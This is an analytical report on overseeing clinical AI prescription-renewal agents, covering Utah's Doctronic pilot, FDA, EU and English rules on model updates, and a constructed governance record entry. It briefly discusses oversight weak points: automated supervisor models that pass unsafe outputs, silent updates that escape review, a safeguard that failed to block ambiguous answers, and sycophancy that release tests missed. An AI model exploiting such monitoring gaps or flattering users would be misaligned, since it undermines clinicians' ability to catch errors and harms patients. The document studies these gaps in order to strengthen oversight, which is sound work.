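Published sources differ on how many reviews the first stage requires. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both describe 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the signed agreement requires 250 patients in total. The drug list has nine classes, so 250 reviews per class would mean 2,250 reviews.

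With only 250 patients, many drugs could reach the second stage with hardly any review. If each patient renewed one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, each drug would be renewed about 1.3 times. The five blood thinners would account for six or seven patients in total, and seven cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 35%.

Accounts of the later stages differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, while the agreement requires a review of every case. In Nolla's first stage, two physicians check each prescription according to Holland & Knight, but only one does according to HealthDay.

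Legion's first stage allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would have a 13% chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, which allows nine disagreements, because it would have about 30. But by then the pharmacy would already have those prescriptions. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including concordance and the share of requests the agent approves, but leaves the state to judge which results are good enough.

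### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every prescription. According to TechTarget, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error from either article.

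The 91% figure is a better measure of concordance than the 97% reported in some accounts. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and in 97% of cases at least one of them considered renewal appropriate. This second review could only raise the figure, because the second physician didn't recheck the renewals that the first had approved. If two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, at least one would approve 99%, while both would approve 83%.

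Neither figure covers the escalations. The table below converts the percentages into rounded counts per 100 cases, assuming that physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the escalations they called too cautious.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| Agent escalated | 9 | 19 |

The first physician agreed with the agent in 85 of the 100 cases. Physicians wanted to hold back about 25 renewals, of which the agent had recommended about six. Those six were not necessarily dangerous. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk of early disagreements between the agent and physicians, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none rated above "minor-to-moderate".

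If all three companies measured concordance in the same way, the 91% figure would fail both Legion's and Nolla's pass marks, and the 97% figure would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. An agreement with a numerical pass mark therefore also has to specify whose opinion counts and what happens when reviewers disagree.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The agreement requires them to be licensed but not independent of the company. The state has since started an outside review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot. The state announced partnerships with third-party evaluators on October 5, 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. The department's announcements from then until November 4 include no results.

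Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after launch. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it, or the state had continued the reviews for longer than the agreement requires. The agreement was due to end on October 24, 2026, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9, but it's unclear whether the state has granted an extension.

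### Why agreement is not correctness

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent misses the spironolactone that the woman on lisinopril gets from another clinic, the reviewing physician won't see the interacting drug either and may approve the renewal. The case would then count as agreement even though the prescription is unsafe.

Doctronic's agent does check Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines, so it might find the spironolactone. Both drugs are on the agent's list. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged in a May 6 memo that Surescripts doesn't reliably include laboratory results, so the agent and the physician might both be unaware that her potassium was high. To catch such cases, some reviewers would have to open the full medical record or speak to the patient.

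According to the state's slides, physicians agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. This is a useful baseline, but physicians can share bad habits. The May memo describes ordinary clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of renewals with little individual review. An agent that matched those clinicians would have high concordance but miss the same problems they do.

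As with automated judges, high agreement can conceal missed errors when unsafe cases are rare. If physicians would approve 95% of requests, an agent that approved everything would meet Nolla's mark for concordance, and only the separate rule against missed hard stops could block it. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the agent and the physician decided independently at their usual rates. The agent that approves everything scores 0. Doctronic's figures give about 0.6, which is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

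An AI's agreement with clinicians on one task is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, although its first-choice diagnosis matched in only 81%. But urgent-care patients usually arrive with a new complaint, whereas a renewal agent mostly has to notice what has changed since the drug was prescribed.

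### What 250 clean cases can hide

If the reviewers find no missed hard stops in the first 250 cases, the formula for clean results gives a 95% upper limit of 1.2% on the true rate. At that rate, the next 1,000 patients would include about 12 missed hard stops, which physicians would discover only after the agent had sent the prescriptions. For Nolla, which has 100 patients in its first stage, the upper limit would be 3% if reviewers found no misses.

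Most of those cases don't test whether the agent stops when it should. If one patient in ten has a hard stop, only 25 of the 250 cases include one, and the agent could be missing one hard stop in nine without the review showing it. Reviewers may also miss a hard stop if the agent never asked the relevant question.

The last stage is even less likely to find rare errors. If an error affects four patients a month, a random 5% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them each month, and a 10% sample has a 34% chance.

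### The licensing board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 members, asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The members wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill is a clinical decision because someone has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

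The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their suggestions. A physician still approved every renewal, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department also invited the board to examine the concordance and escalation data.

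The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, since no renewal could go out without a physician's approval. It is less convincing about the later stages, when the agent will send prescriptions before a physician reviews them. The American College of Physicians objected to renewals that no physician reviews at the time of the decision, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become episodic. It is also hard to hold the state to its promise to act on missed benchmarks, because the agreement gives no numbers for them.

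In the May memo, the state compared the agent with existing practice. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. The state conceded this comparison isn't a complete defence. Missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers, and a pharmacist at least talks to the patient.

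The memo proposes that Doctronic stop renewing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and ask about bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners. Doctronic would also encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit, though they could decline both. The memo justifies making these steps optional partly by stating that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for four drugs on that list: three blood thinners and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone.

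Relations have improved since then. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board now have a joint working group. HealthDay reported that Nolla met with the board before receiving approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### After the model changes

Concordance is measured on the version of the agent that the physicians reviewed. Doctronic's agreement requires monthly reports on approvals, denials, agreement rates, complaints and adverse outcomes. It doesn't require Doctronic to report a model update, repeat a review stage after one, or restore review before prescriptions are issued. It also doesn't name the foundation model, so Doctronic could arguably replace the model without amending the agreement. The published summaries of the Legion and Nolla agreements mention no such requirements,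 though the full agreements may include them.

Yet in its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic promises to use clinical outcomes in training the AI and to update its guidelines and safety parameters regularly. The state can request further information, impose new safeguards or end the pilot at any time, so it could demand a new review after an update, provided it knew about the update.

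The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies running healthcare pilots to publish the date of each move to a new stage and the results that justified it. These general rules, set out in the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, don't mention model updates. The slides for the board list model drift assessment only as an idea for future regulation.

The review results can lead to an update. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. If the tuned agent approved the nine requests in every 100 that it used to escalate unnecessarily, but also three of the 19 that it was right to escalate, concordance would rise from 85% to 91%. The number of approved renewals that a physician would have held back would also rise, from six to nine. A state that looked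 only at overall concordance could take the higher figure as a reason to reduce oversight.

Repeating the first stage after a major update would take little physician time at clinics with as many requests as those in the renewal example. They receive 250 requests in less than two days, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take 12.5 hours. If the new version missed a hard stop in 1.2% of requests, there would be a 95% chance that the review included at least one such case, when a physician could still stop the prescription. A small pilot might need months to collect 250 new requests, so it could start by running the new version on stored requests and keep requiring physician approval until enough new patients had used it.

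## What regulators and accreditors ask for when the system changes

Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't require a new review after a model update, but other rules may. If the law treats the agent as a medical device, the manufacturer has legal duties when the agent changes. Otherwise, most of the work in the US falls to the hospital or clinic that uses it.

### Which agents are medical devices

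The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if its function meets the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for administrative support, electronic patient records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It has also excluded some software that gives recommendations to clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each one themselves. The FDA doesn't expect a submission or registration for some other low-risk software, such as medication reminders (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

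An agent that books appointments is therefore probably not a device, and an agent that only drafts visit notes may not be one either. A renewal agent that sends prescriptions by itself fits the exclusions poorly, because no clinician reviews its reasons before the order goes out. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA's latest paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, and that some agents may fall outside the definition.

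The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can alter a product's regulatory status. For example, a note-drafting agent may become a medical device if the vendor updates it to also tell patients to adjust a dose.

In September 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a possible exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative AI device. Either way,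 hospital governance is the main check on most clinical agents in use in the US. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with unregulated uses until the FDA clarifies what it wants.

### The FDA's change plans

US device law is based on the assumption that a device stays largely the same after the FDA evaluates it, so a manufacturer that wants to change an authorised device often has to make a new submission. Since 2022, manufacturers have had the alternative of submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final but non-binding guidance on these plans for AI devices. A plan has three parts, shown here for a renewal agent as if the FDA had authorised it.

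| Part | What the manufacturer describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | The changes it plans to make | Reword the questions about side effects |
| Method | How it will develop, validate and introduce them | Test 300 new requests from patients with side effects, and release only if the agent misses none |
| Impact assessment | The effects of those changes | Clearer questions may reveal more symptoms, but a badly worded one could hide them |

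If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the manufacturer can reword the questions without a new submission each time. The device must remain safe and effective, and the manufacturer must meet the plan's performance requirements and notify users when required. The plan doesn't cover other changes, such as letting the agent start new drugs.

A new foundation model from an outside supplier is hard to fit into this form, because the manufacturer would have to describe a change that the supplier hasn't yet made and may never fully explain. The manufacturer would also have to assess the impact of a model that could alter every step of the agent's work.

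One way around this is to specify the tests but not the change. Innolitics compares a change plan to test-driven software development, with the tests approved in advance. This only works for failures that the tests cover. OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and tests written a year in advance could also miss a new kind of fault. A narrower plan would be easier to defend. It might allow only a dated model from the same supplier, with the prompt and tools unchanged, and require a new submission if the agent failed any test.

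Like a release gate, even a narrow plan can't stop a silent update. The FDA's binding quality rules have a similar gap. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, points out that after release, a design change triggers verification under these rules, but generative AI can drift without a design change.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a consultation with 26 questions. It shows which duties the FDA is considering but is not binding. The FDA states that the document "does not represent draft or final guidance" and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

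The FDA would rate a device's risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. It runs from giving general information to directing someone to act, then acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting alone. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An agent that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be rated less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. If a clinic stopped requiring a clinician to approve each renewal, its agent would move up the first scale even though the software hadn't changed.

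Before release, the manufacturer would test the device on a set of benchmarks, including tests of whether it detects tool errors and stops for human approval before irreversible actions. The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model alone. The manufacturer might then have to confirm the results in more realistic settings, for example by running the device in the background on real cases.

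Those results would become the baseline for later versions. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring after release:

- **Repeated benchmarking.** The manufacturer periodically tests the device again against the thresholds it met before release. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, become too easy or fail to represent real use.
- **Clinician review of samples.** Independent clinicians check real inputs and outputs. The word "independent" matters, since Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews in Utah.
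- **Drift monitoring.** The manufacturer watches for a decline in performance.

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. At the renewal clinics, such a supervisor could read all 1,000 requests a week, while clinicians can read 100. But it could pass unsafe answers, as automated judges tend to do. If it used the same foundation model as the renewal agent, a single update could also make the agent miss a symptom and the supervisor fail to catch the error. According to Innolitics, the FDA wants an automated judge to be as independent as a human expert would have to be.

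### When another company changes the model

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of controls the FDA is considering for changes in general. These run from simply documenting a change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before making it. A change plan could cover some of the cases in between.

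In Question 24, the FDA asks how device manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that a foundation model's developer makes, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible means. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes, while technical controls could include version pinning or the nightly rerun of test cases that Innolitics suggested to the FDA in October 2024. The nightly rerun has the advantage of working without the supplier's cooperation.

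The FDA also proposes voluntary master files for foundation models. A model developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device manufacturers could cite the file in their submissions with the developer's permission. The FDA suggests including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and "update notification commitments". In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the arrangement to drug regulation, where a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product is safe, because a master file wouldn't authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

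Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains the need for these files. The foundation model can determine when a device refuses a request and how it formats its output, yet the manufacturer may have little information about the model. Suppliers' participation is doubtful, and the FDA writes that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Clinics also wouldn't learn of an update from the files alone, because the files would be confidential.

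### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most contentious question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. It says that a study before release, like a one-time audit, covers only one version and one population, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier clearance, but its point about versions is sound.

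Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the FDA's interest in monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Her argument supports more monitoring but doesn't justify less testing before release.

The FDA argued against the trade a few months before it published the paper. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* describes a petition to exempt some radiology software from review before release. The FDA refused in a letter dated April 1, partly because of variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. That software is more predictable than a language model, so these objections should apply at least as strongly to clinical agents. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar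 trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

The trade can expose patients to failures that a larger test would have found. Suppose the renewal agent makes an unsafe renewal in one of every 500 requests. It has a 55% chance of completing a 300-case test without a failure, but only a 0.25% chance with 3,000 cases. If the clinics start using it after the smaller test and clinicians read 100 random cases a week, they will see their first unsafe renewal after five and a half weeks on average. By then, about 11 patients will have received one. Reading the other 2,700 test cases would have taken clinicians 135 hours at three minutes each, and probably no patient would have been at risk.

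Monitoring is therefore a poor replacement for testing for dangers the manufacturer can already identify, such as a missed interaction. It is more useful for catching silent updates, changes in patients and failures nobody thought to test for. If the FDA accepts monitoring in place of testing, it could limit this to devices whose errors clinicians can catch before they reach a patient.

Many public comments deal with other parts of the paper. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to set clearer criteria for rating risk, to test specific tasks instead of general "competency", and not to presume that a tool is riskier just because patients use it. Hospitals and physicians are more concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical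 devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance because the groups consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

Comments closed on October 19. On December 3, the non-profit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from US hospitals, publish the results in a monitoring tool and test some devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results won't be available soon. The contract covers AI-enabled devices, which leaves out note-drafting agents and other software that the FDA doesn't regulate.

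Formal policy on generative AI may take much longer. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed years later. Congress could act sooner. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft of a bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft has no legal force.

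### The European Union

In the EU, an agent that is a medical device must comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the renewal example, the vendor is the provider and the clinics are the deployers. A medical device with AI is high-risk under the Act if it needs an outside assessment before sale. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list of high-risk uses.

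The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 72 will then require providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 26 will require deployers, such as clinics, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a clinic has reason to think the system presents a risk to health even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, the clinic must inform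 the provider immediately, then the authorities.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, if its provider makes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. As with the FDA's change plans, providers benefit from describing changes in advance, but another company's future model is difficult to describe. A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, so a clinic that thoroughly rewrites its agent's prompt could become legally responsible for the resulting system.

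Since August 2025, the Act has also required suppliers of new foundation models to keep technical documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build on their models. The documentation should help a vendor understand a new version, but the Act sets no notice period for updates.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, and it requires a manufacturer to tell its notified body, the organisation that certifies the device, about planned substantial changes. For some high-risk devices, the manufacturer must also wait for approval. A device still on sale under the EU's previous rules can no longer be sold under them if its design or purpose changes significantly. Under non-binding EU guidance, a changed algorithm generally counts as significant, but a simple bug fix does not.

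### Hospitals and the English safety standards

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. Their guidance is voluntary and applies to clinical AI whether or not the FDA regulates it. They ask hospitals to monitor AI tools after deployment, more closely where the risk is greater, and to report problems to the vendor. They also encourage confidential reporting of safety events so that other hospitals can learn from them. Each hospital still has to choose its own tests and thresholds for an updated agent.

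Health software used in the National Health Service in England must meet national safety standards, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. The 2018 editions require both to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. A manufacturer that modifies its product has to repeat the risk assessment and, if the clinical risk changes, issue a new safety case report. The deploying organisation has to assess the change in its own setting.

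For the renewal agent, the vendor would assess whether the replacement model follows the protocol. The clinics would check what the vendor can't see, such as whether their record templates still give the agent a full allergy list. Neither standard sets a pass mark for a language model, and a silent update could go unassessed by both the vendor and the clinics until someone noticed a change in the agent's behaviour.

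### Who has to act

The table compares these texts for an update that the agent's vendor or its model supplier makes.

| Text and status | Who detects the change | Who retests | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law (binding) and change plan guidance (not binding) | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | The FDA, if the change needs a submission; users, if the plan requires it |
| FDA discussion paper (consultation) | Manufacturer, by means still under discussion | Manufacturer, with independent clinicians reviewing samples | Not settled |
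| EU AI Act (binding, high-risk duties postponed) | Provider; the deployer monitors use | Provider | The assessing body, if the modification is substantial and needs outside assessment |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (binding) | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Notified body, for substantial changes |
| Joint Commission guidance (voluntary) | Hospital, with the vendor's help | Hospital, with the vendor's help | Hospital leaders and the vendor, if there is a problem |
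| DCB0129 (binding in England) | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Deploying organisation, through the safety case report |
| DCB0160 (binding in England) | Deploying organisation | Deploying organisation | Its clinical safety officer |

None of these texts clearly requires a foundation model supplier to warn a clinic before changing the model. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers, and a clinic can ask its vendor for the same terms. A clinic may get much less notice than its vendor does. If the supplier gives the vendor 60 days' notice and the vendor runs its own tests for 45 days before telling anyone, clinics have 15 days left to test the agent with their own templates and patients.

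## What the clinical governance record should hold

A clinical governance record is a care organisation's dated file of the evidence, decisions and incidents for each version of an agent. Suppose the woman on lisinopril arrives in an emergency department with dangerously high potassium, five months after the agent renewed her prescription. The reviewer who investigates joined the clinics last week. With a good record, the reviewer can find out which version of the agent handled the request, what evidence supported its use that day, who approved it and what happened next, without asking anyone who was there.

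The clinics can test their record before anything goes wrong. Once a quarter, someone outside the project could pick a past renewal at random and try to answer those four questions from the file alone. If that person can't answer one of them, the clinics can add the missing information to the record.

### The contents and the reasons for them

The last column of this table distinguishes binding rules from non-binding guidance and published proposals. Items marked "Inference" follow from the ways updates fail, but are not required or recommended in that form by any of the rules or guides described so far.

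| Item | Why a reviewer needs it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and hard stops | To tell a malfunction from something the clinic allowed | Published proposals |
| Version of every component | To know what acted on the patient | Published proposals |
| Change notice and risk class | To see what the clinic knew, and when | English rules require a new risk assessment after a change; inference for the notice |
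| Test sets, run counts, limits and full results | To judge whether the tests could have found the fault | Published proposals for limits set in advance; inference for run counts and failed builds |
| Adversarial findings and fixes | To check whether an update reopened an old weakness | Inference |
| Approval and its conditions | To know who accepted the risk, and on what terms | Guidance; inference for an end date on each condition |
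| Monitoring plan, samples, alarms and responses | To see whether anyone acted | Guidance; EU rules will require monitoring and logs for high-risk systems |
| Incidents and near misses | To find other patients with the same problem | Guidance; English rules require a hazard log |
| Rollback tests | To know whether the clinic could have gone back | Published proposals for rollback criteria; inference for the rehearsal and the last possible date |
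| Next review date | To show when someone must look again | Published template; inference for linking it to the model's retirement |

The file should list the agent's hard stops first. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) argue in *High Time for Pathology AI* that laboratories should specify in advance how an AI tool behaves when it fails or abstains, when it escalates a case and who oversees it. Their staged framework is for pathology, and they say it is not a validated standard, but the advice also suits a renewal agent. If the file doesn't list a new interacting drug as a hard stop, it will be hard to show later that renewing the woman's lisinopril was an error and not something the clinics had accepted.

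The inventory of versions has to include more than the model's name. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) proposes a "digital traceability dossier" for machine learning in laboratories. Each clinical release gets a locked model version and a list of the software and data behind it. If someone changes a threshold or the way inputs are mapped, the laboratory has to reassess its performance claim. The dossier also gives the unit, measurement procedure and platform for each laboratory value. These details matter to the renewal clinics because a new analyser could make this month's potassium results less comparable with those in the agent's tests.

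The file should also list which records the agent could open. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state's renewal pilot should depend on access to a patient's existing health record. Whether or not a clinic requires that access, a reviewer needs to know what the agent could see on the day under review.

Test results mean little without the number of cases, the number of runs per case and the limits the clinic set beforehand. The file should include every case, even those from builds that failed, because filing only the best of ten builds would make the result look stronger than it is. The file should also state what kind of study produced each result. Yousef and colleagues point out that a silent deployment, in which clinicians don't see the output, can test accuracy and technical reliability but can't show how the output would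 change clinicians' decisions.

An approval should list a person, a date, and when each condition ends. The agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic requires written approval for any amendment to the company's proposal, so there should be a document for each approved change to the safety protocol.

The record should include every alarm, even false ones, so that a reviewer can tell which alarms staff checked and which they ignored. Near misses matter as much as injuries, because a clinician who stops a bad renewal has found a fault that could harm the next patient. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to treat "major performance degradation after an update" like any other patient safety event. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in *JAMA*, summarises the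 advice as adding AI incidents to existing safety reporting systems, which staff already know how to use.

People outside the clinic can report a problem with an agent only if they know an agent was involved. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's commentary, asks how prescription records will show that an AI issued a renewal and whether pharmacies will be able to tell. The renewal clinics could put the agent's name and version on every order.

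### A specimen entry

This constructed entry covers the renewal agent's move to a new foundation model.

| Field | Entry 14 |
|---|---|
| Change | Model M-2026-08 replaces M-2025-09. Prompt 31, protocol 7 and tools stay the same. Safeguard 13 replaces 12 in build 2. |
| Notice | Supplier told the vendor on September 1. Vendor told the clinics on September 3. Old model retires on October 31. |
| Risk class | High: the model affects every step, and the agent sends prescriptions itself. |
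| Limits | Set on September 4, before any test. |
| Known gap | No test requests in Spanish. |
| Decision | October 6: the medical director (name and signature) approves build 2 from October 12. A clinician must approve every renewal before it goes out, and requests in Spanish go straight to a clinician. |
| Rollback | Staff practised the switch on October 5, in 20 minutes. After October 31 the only fallback is to process requests by hand, at 50 hours a week. |
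| Monitoring | Once clinicians stop approving every renewal, they read 100 random cases a week. Four serious errors in a week suspend automatic renewals. |
| Next review | November 2. |

The test results follow. All requests came from the clinics' recent records. The vendor used new hard-stop requests for build 2 because its engineers had studied the earlier ones.

| Test | Limit | Build 1, September 11 | Build 2, September 25 |
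|---|---|---|---|
| 300 requests with a hard stop, three runs each | No renewals | 2 requests renewed | None renewed |
| 100 records with prescriptions from other clinics, three runs each | Full list every time | Full list every time | Full list every time |
| 1,000 routine requests, one run each | Unnecessary referrals up by less than 2 points | Up 0.1 points (95% interval −1.2 to +1.4) | Up 0.4 points (−0.9 to +1.7) |
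| The 2,200 forms from those three tests | Safeguard can read all of them | 9 unreadable | All readable |
| 200 attacks | No order reaches the test pharmacy | 4 orders | No orders |

Build 1 failed because the new model sometimes wrote "mild" where the form required "yes" or "no", and the safeguard did not block those answers. The vendor rewrote the safeguard so that anything except a plain "no" sends the case to a clinician. This change probably explains the slight rise in unnecessary referrals in build 2, which stayed within the limit.

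The approval has conditions because the clinics set two requirements on September 4. They would allow a release with a clinician approving each renewal if the agent missed no hard stops in 300 requests. The agent could send renewals by itself only if the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of missed hard stops was below 0.5%. Build 2 met the first requirement but not the second, because no misses in 300 requests gives an upper limit of 0.99%. About 100 requests a week involve a hard stop, so three more weeks without a miss would bring the total to 600 and the upper limit to just under 0.5%. During those weeks, clinicians would have to spend about 40 hours a week checking some 800 proposed renewals, at three minutes each.

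The entry also shows that the old model becomes unavailable on October 31, one day before the three weeks end. If a serious fault emerged at the November review, the clinics couldn't roll back.

On November 2, the clinics added to the record that clinicians had seen 306 more requests with a hard stop and that the agent had missed one. A man wrote that his legs had been "like wood" since he started some new tablets, but the agent recorded no new symptom and proposed a renewal, which the clinician stopped. One miss in 606 requests so far puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.8%, so clinicians must keep approving every renewal. Even with no further misses, that could change only when the total reaches about 950 requests, which would take another three and a half weeks. The clinics will add the man's message to the set of known failures for the next update. These limits assume that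 the clinicians noticed every miss.

### "Vendor confirms performance maintained"

A weaker file might describe the same update as follows: "September 11: agent moved to latest model. Vendor confirms performance maintained."

The vendor could truthfully have written this about build 1, because its rate of unnecessary referrals on the 1,000 routine requests was within 0.1 points of the old version's. But build 1 also renewed two of the 300 prescriptions it should have stopped. At 100 hard-stop requests a week, that rate would produce about two wrong renewals every three weeks.

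The sentence proves very little. "Latest model" doesn't identify a version, so a reviewer in March couldn't tell which model handled the woman's request. "Performance" could refer to accuracy, speed or the quality of the notes. "Maintained" could mean that the vendor ran a non-inferiority test with a margin, or that it tried 50 requests and found no significant difference. The entry doesn't show that anyone at the clinics looked at the evidence or accepted the change. It also records no results to compare the next version with.

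A clinic that receives such a statement can ask the vendor for the exact model ID, how many cases it tested and how many times each, what limits it set and on what date, which cases failed, and what it did not test. A vendor that ran proper tests should be able to answer the same day.

### Tying each decision to its versions

A release entry shows which version was live on a given date, but not what that version did with one patient's request, which software can record automatically. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Duke University for coordination work, such as moving a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility.

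In ClinGuard, a language model proposes an action but can't carry it out. A separate layer of mostly rule-based software, called the sentinel, checks the proposal and can approve it, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person. The system then files a record of the patient data available at that moment, the rules that applied and their versions, the options considered, the verdict and the action. It also stores hashes of the data, the proposal, the sentinel's critique and the action. A hash is a short code computed from a document's exact contents, so changing one digit of a potassium result would produce a different hash.

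The entries form a chain. In simplified form, if $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the code for that entry is

$$h_i=H(e_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

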